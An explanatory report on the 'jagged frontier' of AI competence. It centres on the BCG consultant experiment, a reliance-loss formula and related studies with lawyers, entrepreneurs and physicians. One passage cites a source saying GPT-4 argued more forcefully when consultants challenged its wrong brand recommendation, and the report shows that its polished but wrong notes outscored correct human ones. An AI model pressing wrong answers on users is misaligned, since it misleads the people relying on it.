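# Delegating tasks that lie outside AI's jagged frontier of competence

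## What the jagged frontier means

The jagged frontier is the uneven boundary between the tasks that an AI system does well and those it does badly. This boundary does not match how hard the tasks seem to people, so someone who delegates tasks based on how difficult they look will hand over some of the wrong ones and may get a worse result than they would have alone.

*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, published in *Organization Science* in March 2026, describes an experiment that Fabrizio Dell'Acqua, Edward McFowland and colleagues ran with the Boston Consulting Group (BCG) in 2023. They designed two sets of consulting tasks to be of comparable complexity. One included segmenting the footwear market by type of user. In the other, consultants had to tell a chief executive which of the company's brands had the most room to grow, using a spreadsheet and notes from interviews with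 company insiders. GPT-4, the most capable language model available at the time, did the first kind of task well from straightforward prompts but reached the wrong conclusion on the brand question. The spreadsheet looked complete, but the interviews contained details that changed the answer, and GPT-4 missed their importance even when the prompt included all the material. A consultant comparing the two briefs would have had little reason to expect this failure, and those who had GPT-4 for the brand question were 19 percentage points less likely to get it right than those who worked without it.

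### Where the term comes from

The phrase goes back to the first version of the same study, a September 2023 working paper titled *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*. In it, Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues (2023) wrote that AI does some tasks easily while others, "though seemingly similar in difficulty level, are outside the current capability of AI". Co-author Ethan Mollick explained the image on his blog in *Centaurs and Cyborgs on the Jagged Frontier* (2023). He described a fortress wall that juts out into the countryside in some places and folds back towards the castle in others. A task's distance from the centre represents its difficulty. AI can do the tasks inside the wall, but nobody can see where the wall runs. His example compared writing a sonnet with writing a poem of exactly fifty words. The two seem about equally hard, but GPT-4 wrote good sonnets and kept missing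 the word count, because it processes text in tokens (fragments that need not line up with words).

The usual diagram of the frontier includes a dashed line through tasks that people would call equally hard. In the October 2025 talk *Taking Jaggedness Seriously*, Toner explains that some tasks on that line are well inside the frontier, some are borderline and some are outside. If AI competence followed human difficulty, the frontier would run parallel to the dashed line, and anyone could judge what to delegate by how hard it seemed.

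The team registered its design and main analyses before the experiment, but the registration included neither the "jagged frontier" framing nor a detailed description of the tasks. The frontier is therefore an interpretation, not a hypothesis the team had publicly specified in advance. This doesn't undermine the comparison between consultants with and without GPT-4, because the team assigned access to the tool at random.

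Ten months later, on 25 July 2024, Andrej Karpathy, a founding researcher at OpenAI, used a similar phrase in *Jagged Intelligence*. He described language models that solve complex mathematics problems but make mistakes about whether 9.11 or 9.9 is bigger, or how many r's are in "barrier". In people, he wrote, such abilities are highly correlated and improve together from birth to adulthood. Mollick replied within three minutes with a link to the 2023 paper, and Karpathy answered that maybe he had come across it. O'Toole (2026), in *Phrase*, a note to the American Dialect Society's mailing list, reproduces the exchange with its timestamps and concludes that the paper probably inspired Karpathy's phrase. Press accounts such as Metz (2026), in *How ‘jagged intelligence’ can reframe the AI debate*, credit Karpathy, which is right for the exact words but somewhat unfair because the idea was already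 in the 2023 paper. Karpathy was also describing a property of models, whereas Dell'Acqua and colleagues were interested in people who have work to assign and cannot tell which side of the frontier it falls on.

Most of these early examples no longer hold. By December 2025 Mollick, in *The Shape of AI*, counted very hard mathematics among the things AI does well, though it had been a standard example of a task outside the frontier. His newer example is Cochrane reviews, which pool many medical studies of one question. Researchers had GPT-4.1 reproduce and update twelve of them in two days, work that would traditionally take about twelve work-years. The model screened more than 146,000 citations and extracted data more accurately than human reviewers did. It could not open supplementary files or email a study's authors to ask for unpublished numbers, which human reviewers do routinely. The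 obstacle is access rather than intellect, but the person planning the review still has to keep these tasks for humans, even though they look like drudgery.

### Two ways to draw the line

Dell'Acqua and colleagues have used "frontier" in two senses, which support different claims. The 2023 abstract defines the frontier by what the AI can do, but the introduction to the same paper also refers to tasks that "humans using AI" perform better or worse. By 2026, the abstract used this second sense, describing a jagged frontier in which AI assistance improves performance on some tasks and worsens it on others.

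Under that later definition, a task counts as outside the frontier because people do worse on it with AI, so the claim that AI harms people's work there is partly true by definition. The definition also makes the frontier depend on the users, so better training, a different bonus scheme or a new screen layout could move a task across it without any change to the model.

The experiment was less circular than the wording. For the inside tasks, the team checked in pretests that the AI could produce useful output from simple prompts, and for the outside task, it looked for something at which consultants would excel and AI would struggle. Both checks were of the AI's own work, before any consultant had relied on it.

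From here on, a task is outside the frontier when the AI's own output is worse than what the person would produce unaided, and inside it when the AI's output is at least as good. The unaided baseline is how well the same people do the task without AI. Whether anyone comes to harm is a separate question, which depends on what people do with the output.

*Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, measures jaggedness in much this way. It subtracts the human average on a task from the model's score and divides the result by the human standard deviation. On a 2025 mathematics competition, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 13.20, while people averaged 6.24 with a standard deviation of 3.5, so the model was 1.99 standard deviations above the human average. On a set of visual puzzles, it solved 41%, while people averaged 64.2%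 with a standard deviation of 22.8 points, so it was 1.02 standard deviations below. Its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, solved 75% of the same puzzles, 0.47 standard deviations above the human average, which moved the task inside the frontier when the comparison is with the average person.

Morris and colleagues also summarize such a profile as one number, the standard deviation of a model's scores across tasks after extreme values are capped. The number is zero for a model that is equally far below people at everything. Such a model would be weak but not jagged, and it would do little of the kind of damage discussed here because its users would soon learn not to use it.

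The frontier is measured against a population, but a particular person decides whether to delegate a task. If an AI system gets a task right half the time, that task is outside the frontier for a consultant who would get it right four times in five, but inside it for a trainee who would get it right two times in five.

This definition places some tasks outside the frontier even though assistance improves the result. A draft that is worse than the person's own work can still help, for example by reminding her of a point she had forgotten. A manager who only wants to know whether to buy licences might well prefer the definition by use. But that definition is less helpful for explaining why people come to harm, because the harm is already part of it.

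### Delegation, reliance and their mistakes

Delegating means handing a task, or a step of it, to an AI system and building on the result. Reliance is the share of cases in which a person adopts the AI's answer instead of working out their own. If a consultant sends every brand question to a chatbot but still does her own analysis for most of them, she delegates often but her reliance is low.

Reliance is hard to measure because, when a person and an AI give the same answer, an observer cannot tell whether the person followed the AI or would have reached that answer anyway. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) therefore defines reliance as the probability that a person goes with the AI's answer when it differs from their own.

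Over-delegation means delegating tasks that would have gone better if the person had kept them, taking time and effort into account. Under-delegation means keeping work that the AI would have done better. Over-delegation differs from delegating tasks outside the frontier because it also depends on the time and effort involved. A slightly worse summary that saves an hour may be worthwhile when the stakes are low. The AI's output may also be a little better than the person's own and still not be worth the time it takes to brief the system and check the result.

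Both mistakes concern what a person could reasonably expect, but much of the research on reliance measures how each case turned out. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure reliance, reports that over-reliance commonly means accepting incorrect AI advice and under-reliance means rejecting correct advice. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) uses a stricter scheme that starts from the person's first answer. It defines over-reliance as switching from a right answer to the AI's wrong one, and "incorrect self-reliance" as keeping a wrong answer when the AI had the right one.

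Guo and colleagues object that scoring reliance by outcomes leads to contradictions. Suppose people with AI do better than people alone but worse than the AI alone. This suggests they should have followed the AI more. Yet when researchers sort the errors in such experiments, they find that most of the loss came from accepting wrong recommendations, which the usual definition labels over-reliance. The same people therefore appear to have relied on the AI both too little and too much. Guo and colleagues avoid this contradiction by comparing people with a rational decision-maker who has the same information and also cannot know the outcome. Over-delegation is judged similarly. If the AI is right nine times in ten on a kind of task and the person eight times in ten, handing a task over was not a mistake merely because the AI got that one wrong.

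### The basic formula

With these terms the cost of relying on AI outside the frontier takes one line of algebra. Let h be the probability that the person is right unaided, a the probability that the AI is right, and r the reliance. The person works out her own answer in a share 1 − r of cases and adopts the AI's in the rest, so

assisted accuracy = (1 − r)h + ra

and the loss against the unaided baseline is

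h − [(1 − r)h + ra] = r(h − a).

If a person gets 80% of tasks right alone (h = 0.80), the AI gets 50% right (a = 0.50), and she adopts its answer on 40% of tasks (r = 0.40), her accuracy falls by 12 percentage points. Out of 100 tasks, she does 60 herself and gets 48 right. She adopts the AI's answer on the other 40, of which 20 are right. Her total is 68, compared with 80 if she had worked alone.

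The loss is a product, so it is zero if either factor is zero. A person who never adopts the AI's answer loses no accuracy, however bad the AI is. Researchers can test for harm outside the frontier by measuring h in a group without AI, a by running the AI alone, and r by watching what people do, then checking whether the predicted loss occurs. Inside the frontier, relying on the AI raises accuracy instead. If a were 0.90, the same reliance of 0.40 would raise accuracy to 0.84, and adopting every answer would add another 6 percentage points.

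The formula assumes that whether the person relies on the AI is unrelated to which of them would have been right. Suppose, for illustration, that their errors are independent. Then of the 100 tasks, both are right on 40, only the person on 40, only the AI on 10, and neither on 10. If she adopts the AI's answer on a random 40% of tasks, she loses 16 right answers and gains 4, which is again a net loss of 12. With the same reliance of 0.40 but a perfect sense of when to defer, she could adopt the AI's answer on the 10 tasks that only it gets right and on 30 where it makes no difference, and score 90. At worst, she would defer on exactly the 40 tasks that only she had right, and score 40.

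*An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Jakubik, Schöffer and colleagues, 2022) makes the same point for yes-or-no lending decisions. If an AI is right two-thirds of the time and people follow two-thirds of its recommendations, accuracy can be anywhere from 33.3% to 100%, depending on which recommendations they follow. Guo and colleagues therefore split the shortfall into a loss from relying on the AI too often or too rarely and a loss from relying on it in the wrong cases.

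Radiology shows that the second kind is a practical problem. *A Better Way to Think About AI* (The Atlantic, 2025) quotes researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who gave radiologists the predictions of a diagnostic tool that outperformed two-thirds of them. On average, the radiologists did not improve. If the tool was also better than their average, the formula predicts a gain from any reliance on it, so the radiologists either ignored it or, more plausibly, followed and overruled it in the wrong cases.

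The other assumption is that the person never catches a wrong answer on review. A reviewer who notices some of the wrong answers and redoes those tasks recovers part of the 12 points. How much she recovers depends on the catch rate, the probability that she notices a wrong answer.

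## The consultant experiment

In the BCG experiment, Dell'Acqua and colleagues measured two of the quantities in that formula: how often consultants answered the brand question correctly on their own, and how often they did so with GPT-4 available. Their main text doesn't report GPT-4's accuracy when it worked alone, so readers have to use the other numbers to calculate how heavily the consultants relied on it.

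### The set-up

The 758 participants made up about 7% of BCG's individual-contributor consultants, who do the casework and do not manage others. They were early in their careers, and many had degrees from universities such as Harvard, Yale and Oxford. Another 94 consultants answered the enrolment survey but did not complete the experiment.

The team ran two separate arms, in which 385 consultants worked on the footwear tasks, which lay inside the frontier, and 373 others worked on the brand question, which lay outside it. Everyone first did an assessment task of the same type as their main one without AI, so that the team could measure each person's unaided skill.

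For the main task, Dell'Acqua and colleagues randomly assigned each consultant to one of three groups. One group worked without AI. Another had a chat tool that ran on GPT-4. The third had the same tool and an overview of prompt engineering (wording requests to a language model), with videos and documents that illustrated good technique. The researchers reported in their 2023 working paper that they balanced the groups on gender, office location, time at BCG, openness to innovation and whether English was the person's first language.

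Every consultant with access to the tool got GPT-4 as it stood at the end of April 2023, with default settings, so the results concern a model that is now several generations old. The tool logged each prompt and reply, and 97.6% of these consultants used it at least once during the main task.

The consultants had real but modest incentives to perform well. Those who made an honest effort earned an "office contribution" credit that counted towards their annual bonus. The bottom 5% of performers lost the credit, and supervisors learned who was in the top 20%. Consultants earned nothing extra for finishing quickly. A senior manager at BCG told Dell'Acqua and colleagues that the firm does not count the hours spent on a piece of work if it is delivered on time.

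The average results for the three groups were as follows.

| | No AI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 with overview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Footwear: grade (1–10) | 4.38 | 5.68 | 5.86 |
| Footwear: share of the 18 tasks completed | 82% | 91% | 93% |
| Footwear: minutes to reach the last task | 84 | 61 | 65 |
| Brand question: correct answers | 84.5% | 70.6% | 60.0% |
| Brand question: minutes spent | 38 | 31 | 26 |
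| Brand question: coherence of the note (1–10) | 5.86 | 6.90 | 7.33 |

### Results inside the frontier

In the footwear arm, consultants had 90 minutes to complete 18 tasks. They proposed ten ideas for a new shoe, picked one, segmented the market, wrote slogans and a press release, and finally outlined a long article. Those with GPT-4 completed 12.2% more tasks, worked about 25% faster and earned grades about 32% higher. The overview raised grades a little further.

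Many accounts of the study give the quality gain as 40%, a figure from the 2023 working paper. Two people graded each answer for that paper, and some of the graders worked at BCG. For the published version, three business-school students graded each answer, and the estimated gain fell to about 33%. No set of graders found a loss, but the size of the gain depended a good deal on who graded the answers. When GPT-4 graded them, the gain was 17% to 19%. Design students with experience in footwear rated the individual shoe ideas only 12% to 14% more creative, but when three of them graded all 18 tasks, they found a slightly larger gain than the business students had.

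Weaker consultants seemed to gain the most. According to the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard's *Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work* (2026), consultants in the lower half on the assessment task improved by 31% with GPT-4, and those in the upper half by 11%. These figures compare each person's score with their earlier one, so part of the difference would appear even without AI, because people who do unusually badly on one task tend to score nearer the average on the next.

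How the consultants used GPT-4's text is more relevant to reliance. In the working paper, Dell'Acqua and colleagues compared each submitted answer with the most similar reply the consultant received, and counted the character edits needed to turn one into the other. They scaled the result so 1 means a verbatim copy and 0 means every character changed. The most common average score was about 0.87, equivalent to changing a few words. Consultants who copied more earned higher grades, and those who had seen the overview copied more.

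The team warned against assuming that copying GPT-4's output was simply laziness, since a consultant might have spent half an hour getting a good reply before pasting it in. Copying did not hurt performance on these tasks. BCG's own account, *How People Can Create—and Destroy—Value with Generative AI* (Candelon, Krayer and colleagues, 2023), says that when a task suits GPT-4, people's efforts to improve its output can make it worse.

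### The brand question step by step

The other 373 consultants advised the chief executive of Kleding, a hypothetical company. In the assessment task, they told him which sales channel (the company's own stores, its franchise stores or its online shop) to focus on for profit growth. They had a spreadsheet of financial data and a file of interviews with company insiders. The main task had the same format, but they advised him on which of three brands (Kleding Man, Kleding Woman or Kleding Kids) to invest in to raise revenue. They had up to an hour to write a note of 500 to 750 words that named a brand, defended the choice with data or quotations, and proposed inventive actions to improve the brand.

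The spreadsheet seemed complete, but the interviews changed what its figures meant, and the two files together supported a different brand from the one GPT-4 recommended. According to the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard, GPT-4 handled the surface numbers correctly but missed the clue in the interviews. A consultant could therefore not have caught the mistake by checking the arithmetic, only by going back to the interviews with the brand question in mind.

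The team placed the rest of the assignment, the persuasive part of the 600-word note, inside the frontier. The consultant should therefore have made the one judgement personally and left the several paragraphs of prose to GPT-4, which could write them better. Refusing to use GPT-4 at all would also have been a mistake, though a smaller one.

BCG consultants marked the recommendations as right or wrong. GPT-4 also marked them and agreed with their marks more than 97% of the time. Without AI, 109 of 129 consultants named the right brand, compared with 84 of 119 with GPT-4 and 75 of 125 with both GPT-4 and the overview.

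Taken together, 65% of the consultants with GPT-4 were right, compared with 84.5% of those without it. The 2023 abstract gave the difference as "19 percentage points", but the abstract of the published article has "19% less likely", which a reader could easily take for a relative drop. The relative drop is 23%, which is presumably the source of the "23% worse" in Tech Newsday's *BCG calls generative AI double-edged sword*. The same result also means that the share of wrong answers more than doubled, from 15.5% to 35%.

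With a few hundred people, the estimate is not very precise, and a standard 95% interval calculated from the counts runs from about 11 to 28 points. Even an 11-point loss would be serious for a firm that sells recommendations.

The gap between the two groups with GPT-4 is much less certain. Consultants who had seen the overview did 10.6 points worse than those who had only the tool, a difference that is significant at the 10% level but not at the usual 5%. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 1 point in the overview's favour to about 22 points against it. The overview may have made almost no difference. Training in prompts could also have made people more gullible, which would be consistent with the heavier copying in the footwear arm. The data do make it unlikely that the overview protected consultants much, which matters because a firm might well offer that kind of training as a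 safeguard.

### Less time and better prose

Consultants without AI spent 38 minutes on the brand question. Those with GPT-4 spent 31 minutes, and those who had also seen the overview spent 26. Everyone had an hour, so a shortage of time does not explain the errors.

The time saved is weaker evidence of careless checking than it seems. GPT-4 can draft a 600-word note almost at once, so a consultant who read every interview twice and then had GPT-4 write up her conclusion would also have finished early. We can't tell from the timing data whether a consultant was careful or careless. The data do show that the average consultant with GPT-4 handed in the note with about half an hour left, which could have been used to reread the interviews.

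BCG consultants from outside the experiment and a separate group of business students also scored the notes for clarity, persuasiveness and coherent reasoning, without knowing which brand was correct. Compared with notes written without GPT-4, notes written with it scored 1.05 points higher, and notes written with both GPT-4 and the overview scored 1.47 points higher. Dell'Acqua and colleagues called this measure "recommendation quality" in 2023. The published article calls it "subjective coherence quality", which is more accurate because a note could score well and still recommend the wrong brand.

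The scores rose for wrong answers as well as right ones. Among consultants who chose the wrong brand, notes written without AI averaged 5.3. GPT-4 raised that by about 1.8 points, or about 1.4 for those who had seen the overview, to roughly 7. Notes that named the right brand and were written without AI averaged just under 6, so a chief executive choosing between these and the wrong GPT-4 notes by how well they argued would usually have picked a wrong one.

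This comparison is rougher than the main result. Only 20 consultants got the question wrong without AI, so the 5.3 is based on few notes. Access to GPT-4 was also random, but who answered wrongly was not, so the people who failed unaided may differ from those who failed with help. Even so, the coherence score was no use as a warning. Candelon and colleagues drew the same conclusion about the consultants, writing that GPT-4's persuasiveness makes it hard to notice when the model does not suit the task.

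### How much reliance the results imply

In the loss formula r(h − a), the unaided baseline h is now 0.845, and the losses are 0.139 for the group with GPT-4 and 0.245 for the group that also had the overview. Suppose that GPT-4 always picked the wrong brand when left to itself and that no consultant who adopted its answer ever caught the mistake. Then GPT-4's own accuracy a is 0, and the reliance r is the loss divided by h:

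0.139 / 0.845 = 0.16 for GPT-4 alone, and 0.245 / 0.845 = 0.29 with the overview.

The 16% and 29% figures were calculated for this report from the published percentages; Dell'Acqua and colleagues do not report them. For the two groups together, the same calculation gives 23%, equal to the relative drop in correct answers. When the AI is always wrong, each consultant who adopts its answer loses any chance she had of being right, so the relative drop in correct answers equals the share of consultants who adopt the AI's answer.

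Both assumptions push the estimate down. If GPT-4 sometimes found the right brand, it takes more reliance to produce the same loss:

| GPT-4's own accuracy | Implied reliance with GPT-4 | Implied reliance with the overview |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 16% | 29% |
| 25% | 23% | 41% |
| 50% | 40% | 71% |
| 60% | 57% | 100% |

The last row is an upper limit on GPT-4's accuracy when working alone. If GPT-4 had been right more than 60% of the time, the group with the overview would have scored above 60% even by copying every answer. Explaining the group's result would then require reliance above 100%, or consultants who followed GPT-4 mostly when it was wrong.

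Catching errors has a similar effect. If consultants caught half of the wrong answers they first adopted, and redid those analyses as well as they would have alone, about 33% and 58% of them would have had to adopt GPT-4's wrong answer at first to produce the same drop in correct answers. The figures of 16% and 29% are therefore best read as the share of consultants who ended up with GPT-4's wrong brand after any checking.

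On the lowest estimates, most consultants used GPT-4 but did not rely on its answer about the brand. That is quite possible, because a consultant could do the analysis herself and use GPT-4 only to write the note, as some did. The damage would then come from a minority, perhaps one consultant in four or five. On the higher estimates, GPT-4 did less badly on the case and far more consultants deferred to it. The published results don't show which estimates are right, though a firm's remedy would depend on the answer. It might look for the heavy delegators if there were only a few, but would have to change how everyone works if most people deferred.

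A low score could also have several causes. Some consultants may never have opened the interviews. Others may have read them after seeing GPT-4's answer and found what they expected to find. A few may have chosen the right brand first, then changed their answer because of GPT-4's arguments. This is plausible because *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks* (Stackpole, 2026) describes how its arguments became more forceful when consultants challenged it. The formula counts all of these cases as reliance.

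The Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard is firmer about the cause, saying in its summary that over-reliance, "not ignorance of the task, was the mechanism of failure". It is right to rule out ignorance, because the consultants without AI showed that people like them could do the task. Over-reliance is a very likely explanation, but it is still an inference. Dell'Acqua and colleagues wrote in 2023 that the consultants who did badly tended to adopt GPT-4's output blindly, but they measured copying only in the footwear arm, where it was associated with better grades. A similar measure for the brand question would have been far more informative.

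### Objections and replies

The study gives strong evidence that access to GPT-4 made these consultants worse at this task, though it is harder to say what else follows. It assigned access at random, and adjusting for assessment results, background and earlier experience with ChatGPT barely changes the estimated losses, from 13.9 and 24.5 points to 14.5 and 24.8. The losses also pass a stricter test that accounts for the number of comparisons.

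The most important objection is that the experiment included only one task outside the frontier, and it was chosen to make GPT-4 fail. According to the working paper, Dell'Acqua and colleagues went through several versions of the case and found it difficult to come up with a task on which skilled consultants would consistently beat the model. The 19 points therefore measure the damage on a case built to produce it. A manager cannot infer from them how often such cases come up in a normal week, and the team's difficulty in finding one suggests that, for short written assignments of this kind, they may not have been very common even in 2023.

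In the published article, Dell'Acqua and colleagues call the single task "an inherent limitation" but argue that even one hard problem beyond the AI's abilities can lower overall performance if people rely too heavily on the output. That is true, and one well-made case is enough to show that the harm is possible, but not to estimate its size across a whole job. Readers also can't subtract the loss in one arm from the gain in the other, because the loss is in the share of correct answers and the gain is in quality grades. The team defends using both measures by saying that consulting firms judge work this way, with rubrics for open-ended writing and a right answer for a strategy case. It concedes that subjective grades may be biased.

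The researchers have a better answer to the criticism that the case was artificial. They based it on the business cases that BCG uses in job interviews, and senior BCG staff helped write it. Eleven of the firm's managing directors and partners confirmed that the skills it tests matter for hiring and promotion. This makes the case realistic, but not necessarily typical.

The missing score for GPT-4 alone is a more annoying gap, because it would have been easy to fill. The main text does not report how many times the team ran the brand question in its pretests or how often GPT-4 answered wrongly. At default settings a language model can give different answers to the same prompt, so "GPT-4 fails this task" might mean that it failed every time or two times in three. Any success rate below 84.5% puts the task outside the frontier for these consultants, so the label is probably correct. But without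 GPT-4's score, nobody can choose a row in the table above or test whether the formula predicts the loss.

The experiment also did not isolate the effect of delegation. Access to GPT-4 was random, but the consultants chose how to use it. The 19-point loss is therefore an average over people who handed GPT-4 the whole question and people who used it to tidy their sentences. If those who made their own choice of brand lost little, those who left the choice to GPT-4 must have lost much more. If GPT-4 was always wrong, the chance of success for people who adopted its answer fell from 84.5% to zero.

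The team acknowledges that the setting also encouraged people to use AI. An employer that supplies a tool for an experiment, and trains some of the staff in it, fairly clearly implies that the tool is suitable. Dell'Acqua and colleagues note that in offices where people choose for themselves, early adopters are disproportionately male and more confident with technology. It is unclear whether such people would have been harder or easier to mislead.

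The experiment also did not really test whether people misjudge where the jagged frontier lies, although the frontier is the idea that made the result famous. The preregistration left the frontier out, and the main analysis does not include the consultants' own views of how hard each task was or how well they expected GPT-4 to do. The published discussion suggests that losses of this kind can arise when an AI does exceptionally well on neighbouring tasks. That may be right, but the 373 consultants who faced the brand question never did the footwear tasks, and the only neighbouring success they saw during the main task was GPT-4's skill at writing the note. Any other false confidence came from the overview or from outside the experiment.

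The participants were relatively inexperienced, and Dell'Acqua and colleagues say that the findings may differ for more experienced managers. It is unclear in which direction. Consultants who had been at BCG for a year or less were about 12 percentage points less likely to name the right brand, so experience seems to help with the case. But that estimate pools all three groups, so it doesn't show whether experience also helps a person resist a wrong answer from GPT-4. A partner who has seen fifty retail companies might notice the clue in the interviews at once, or might miss it because they no longer read interview notes.

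Finally, the team limits its claims to work in which quality within a deadline matters more than speed. It expects the effects could differ substantially in call centres or piecework, where finishing sooner brings a reward. It does not say in which direction, but they would probably be worse for a task like this one. A third of the BCG consultants with GPT-4 recommended the wrong brand to the chief executive even though they had about half an hour to spare and nothing to gain by finishing early.

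## Results in other occupations

The 19-point loss at BCG came from one case that Dell'Acqua and colleagues designed so that GPT-4 would get it wrong. Other researchers have given language models to law students, small-business owners, physicians and a second group of BCG consultants, and most of these groups did better with AI than without it. But some people did worse with it, and the loss formula r(h − a) may help identify them. A wrong answer from the AI does no harm if the person would have been wrong anyway, so the loss depends on the unaided baseline h as much as on the AI's accuracy a.

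### When the person would have failed too

The best counterexample comes from BCG itself. *Generative AI and the Temporary Upskilling of Knowledge Workers*, by Wiles, Krayer and colleagues, describes an experiment in which GPT-4 helped consultants with tasks it could not solve alone.

BCG data scientists and researchers at OpenAI wrote three 90-minute tasks, one each in coding, statistics and prediction. They wanted problems that BCG would normally give to a data scientist and that ChatGPT could not finish without human input at several steps. Wiles and colleagues started with 986 consultants, most of whom reported no coding experience, and randomly assigned them to ChatGPT or to a control group. The ChatGPT group had 20 minutes of training in ChatGPT, and the control group had 20 minutes in Stack Overflow (a question-and-answer site for programmers) and similar public resources. Each consultant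 then got two of the three tasks. Data scientists did the same tasks without AI to set a benchmark.

Consultants with ChatGPT outscored the control group by 49 percentage points on coding, 20 on statistics and 17 on prediction. As a group they did not match the data scientists, although those who already had some coding skills matched them on coding and statistics. The abstract gives a sample of 573, but 487 of the original 986 people submitted work. The estimates could be off if the people who gave up with ChatGPT differed from those who gave up without it, but the difference would have to be large to produce a 49-point gap.

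Both BCG experiments used GPT-4 on tasks chosen to be too hard for it. They differed most obviously in how well the consultants could do the tasks alone. On the brand question, 84.5% of consultants were right without help, so a wrong answer from GPT-4 usually replaced a right one. The data-science tasks were outside the consultants' own skills, so GPT-4's mistakes replaced few right answers. In the formula, the loss cannot exceed h, so someone who would succeed 5% of the time alone can lose at most 5 percentage points, even if she copies an AI that is always wrong.

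If ChatGPT's incomplete attempt was still better than a novice's, the data-science tasks were inside the frontier for the novices but probably outside it for the data scientists. The data scientists worked without ChatGPT, so we don't know whether access to it would have made their work worse. Wiles and colleagues scored everyone relative to the data scientists' average, which shows how much of the gap between novices and data scientists ChatGPT closed, but not how often a novice would have succeeded alone.

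A low baseline explains why the consultants had little to lose, but not why they gained so much. The formula treats a task as one answer that a person either adopts or works out herself. These tasks had several parts, and ChatGPT could do and explain many of them while the consultant did the rest. Mistakes may also have been easier to spot, since broken code often produces an error message and a wrong brand recommendation does not. The gain was largest in coding, which fits that explanation, but GPT-4 may simply have been better at coding than at prediction. Comparing the two BCG experiments therefore doesn't isolate the effect of the baseline, but it does show that people can use AI on a task it fails at without doing worse themselves.

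The consultants who used ChatGPT seem to have benefited only while they had it. When they later answered technical questions without it, they did no better than the control group. They were also worse at guessing which problems ChatGPT could solve, which would matter on a task they could have done well alone.

### When skill varies within a group

If whether AI hurts someone's performance depends on how well they would do without it, the same system should help weak performers and hurt strong ones on the same task. For example, if an AI gets 70% of exam questions right and every student copies all its answers, a student who would have scored 50% gains 20 points and one who would have scored 90% loses 20.

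In *AI Assistance in Legal Analysis*, Choi and Schwarcz (2023) found roughly this pattern in law exams. The study had 48 students, according to JD Journal's *AI Boosts Performance for Low-Achieving Law Students, But Hinders Top Performers* (2023). They sat one exam without AI, then had training in GPT-4 and sat another with it. According to Practice Source, scores rose by 29 percentage points on average and by 45 points among weak students, but fell by about 20 among the strongest. GPT-4 helped with multiple-choice questions and made no difference to the essays.

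The drop in the top students' scores is less certain than these figures suggest, because Choi and Schwarcz compared each student's result with the same student's earlier exam. As with the before-and-after scores in the footwear arm at BCG, a drift back towards the average would exaggerate the difference between how strong and weak students' scores changed, though it could not produce the average gain. JD Journal reports that Schwarcz offers a different explanation, that students stop thinking a problem through when the AI has already set it out for them. That is plausible, but the before-and-after comparison can't distinguish this effect from bad luck on the second exam.

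Choi and Schwarcz also graded exams that GPT-4 wrote alone, which many studies of this kind omit. With basic prompts, its exams earned mediocre grades. With the best prompts, Choi and Schwarcz report, it outscored the average student, even the average student who had its help. The AI's accuracy a depends on the prompt as well as the model, so a better prompt could move an exam inside the frontier for a student whose grade would otherwise have suffered from using the AI.

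In a later experiment with a stronger design, Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz (*Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, 2024) randomly assigned law students to do realistic legal tasks with or without GPT-4, and graded the work without knowing who had used it. GPT-4 made the students much faster but improved the quality of their work only slightly and inconsistently. Where quality improved, the least skilled students gained most. The results are better evidence that GPT-4 helps weak students than that it hurts strong ones.

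Small-business owners in Kenya showed the reverse pattern. In *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024) ran a field experiment with 640 entrepreneurs, giving a randomly chosen group access to a GPT-4 assistant and measuring how its advice affected revenues and profits. The version published in *Management Science*, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, reports no detectable average effect. The assistant lowered performance by nearly 10% for entrepreneurs whose businesses had been doing badly at the start, while those whose businesses had been doing well may have gained more than 15%. These estimates compare businesses with and without the assistant within each group, so a return to normal after an unusually good or bad period doesn't explain them.

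The weaker owners still had something to lose by taking advice, because even a struggling shop has revenue that a bad decision can destroy. An owner who cuts her prices on poor advice, for example, may lose income that she would have kept by doing nothing. Business advice also has no set of correct answers to check against, so nobody can measure GPT-4's accuracy here or say in advance which suggestions were outside the frontier.

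Strong and weak performers chose to implement different suggestions, which seems to explain the difference in their results. Neither the questions they asked nor the answers they received appear to explain it, so the published analysis doesn't support ICTworks's claim that weak performers brought harder problems to the assistant. Owners who are better at running a business are probably also better at recognizing bad business advice. If so, the stronger owners chose better when to rely on GPT-4, but didn't necessarily rely on it more or less often.

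Skilled people can therefore lose more from wrong AI advice, because they would get more answers right on their own, but they are also better at rejecting it. Neither effect seems to be stronger in general. *AI and jobs* (del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues, 2025), a review of the wider literature, concludes that novices tend to gain more from language models on simple tasks but that the evidence on complex tasks is mixed. It also found that over 70% of the experiments used simple, well-defined tasks, so the claim that AI mainly helps weaker workers may not carry over to harder work.

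### Physicians who received wrong advice

Medicine allows a more direct test because researchers can choose cases with a known diagnosis and plant errors in the advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomized trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All had completed 20 hours of training in AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, which about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician. For half of the physicians, the researchers had inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the cases.

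Physicians given error-free advice scored 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for those given flawed advice. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 points (95% confidence interval about 8 to 20). The flawed advice contained errors in only half the cases, so the loss on those cases was probably about 28 points if the two groups did equally well on the others.

This is good evidence that wrong advice is worse than right advice, but a hospital would also want to know whether it is worse than no advice. The trial had no group without AI, so part of the 14-point difference could reflect help that physicians didn't receive rather than harm. *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* (Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues, 2026) cites another trial, also in a low-resource setting, in which physicians with similar training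 scored 71.4% with a language model and 42.6% without. If the Pakistani physicians would have scored near 42.6% unaided, even advice that was wrong half the time may have left them better off than working alone. This is only a possibility, because the two trials may have used different cases and scoring.

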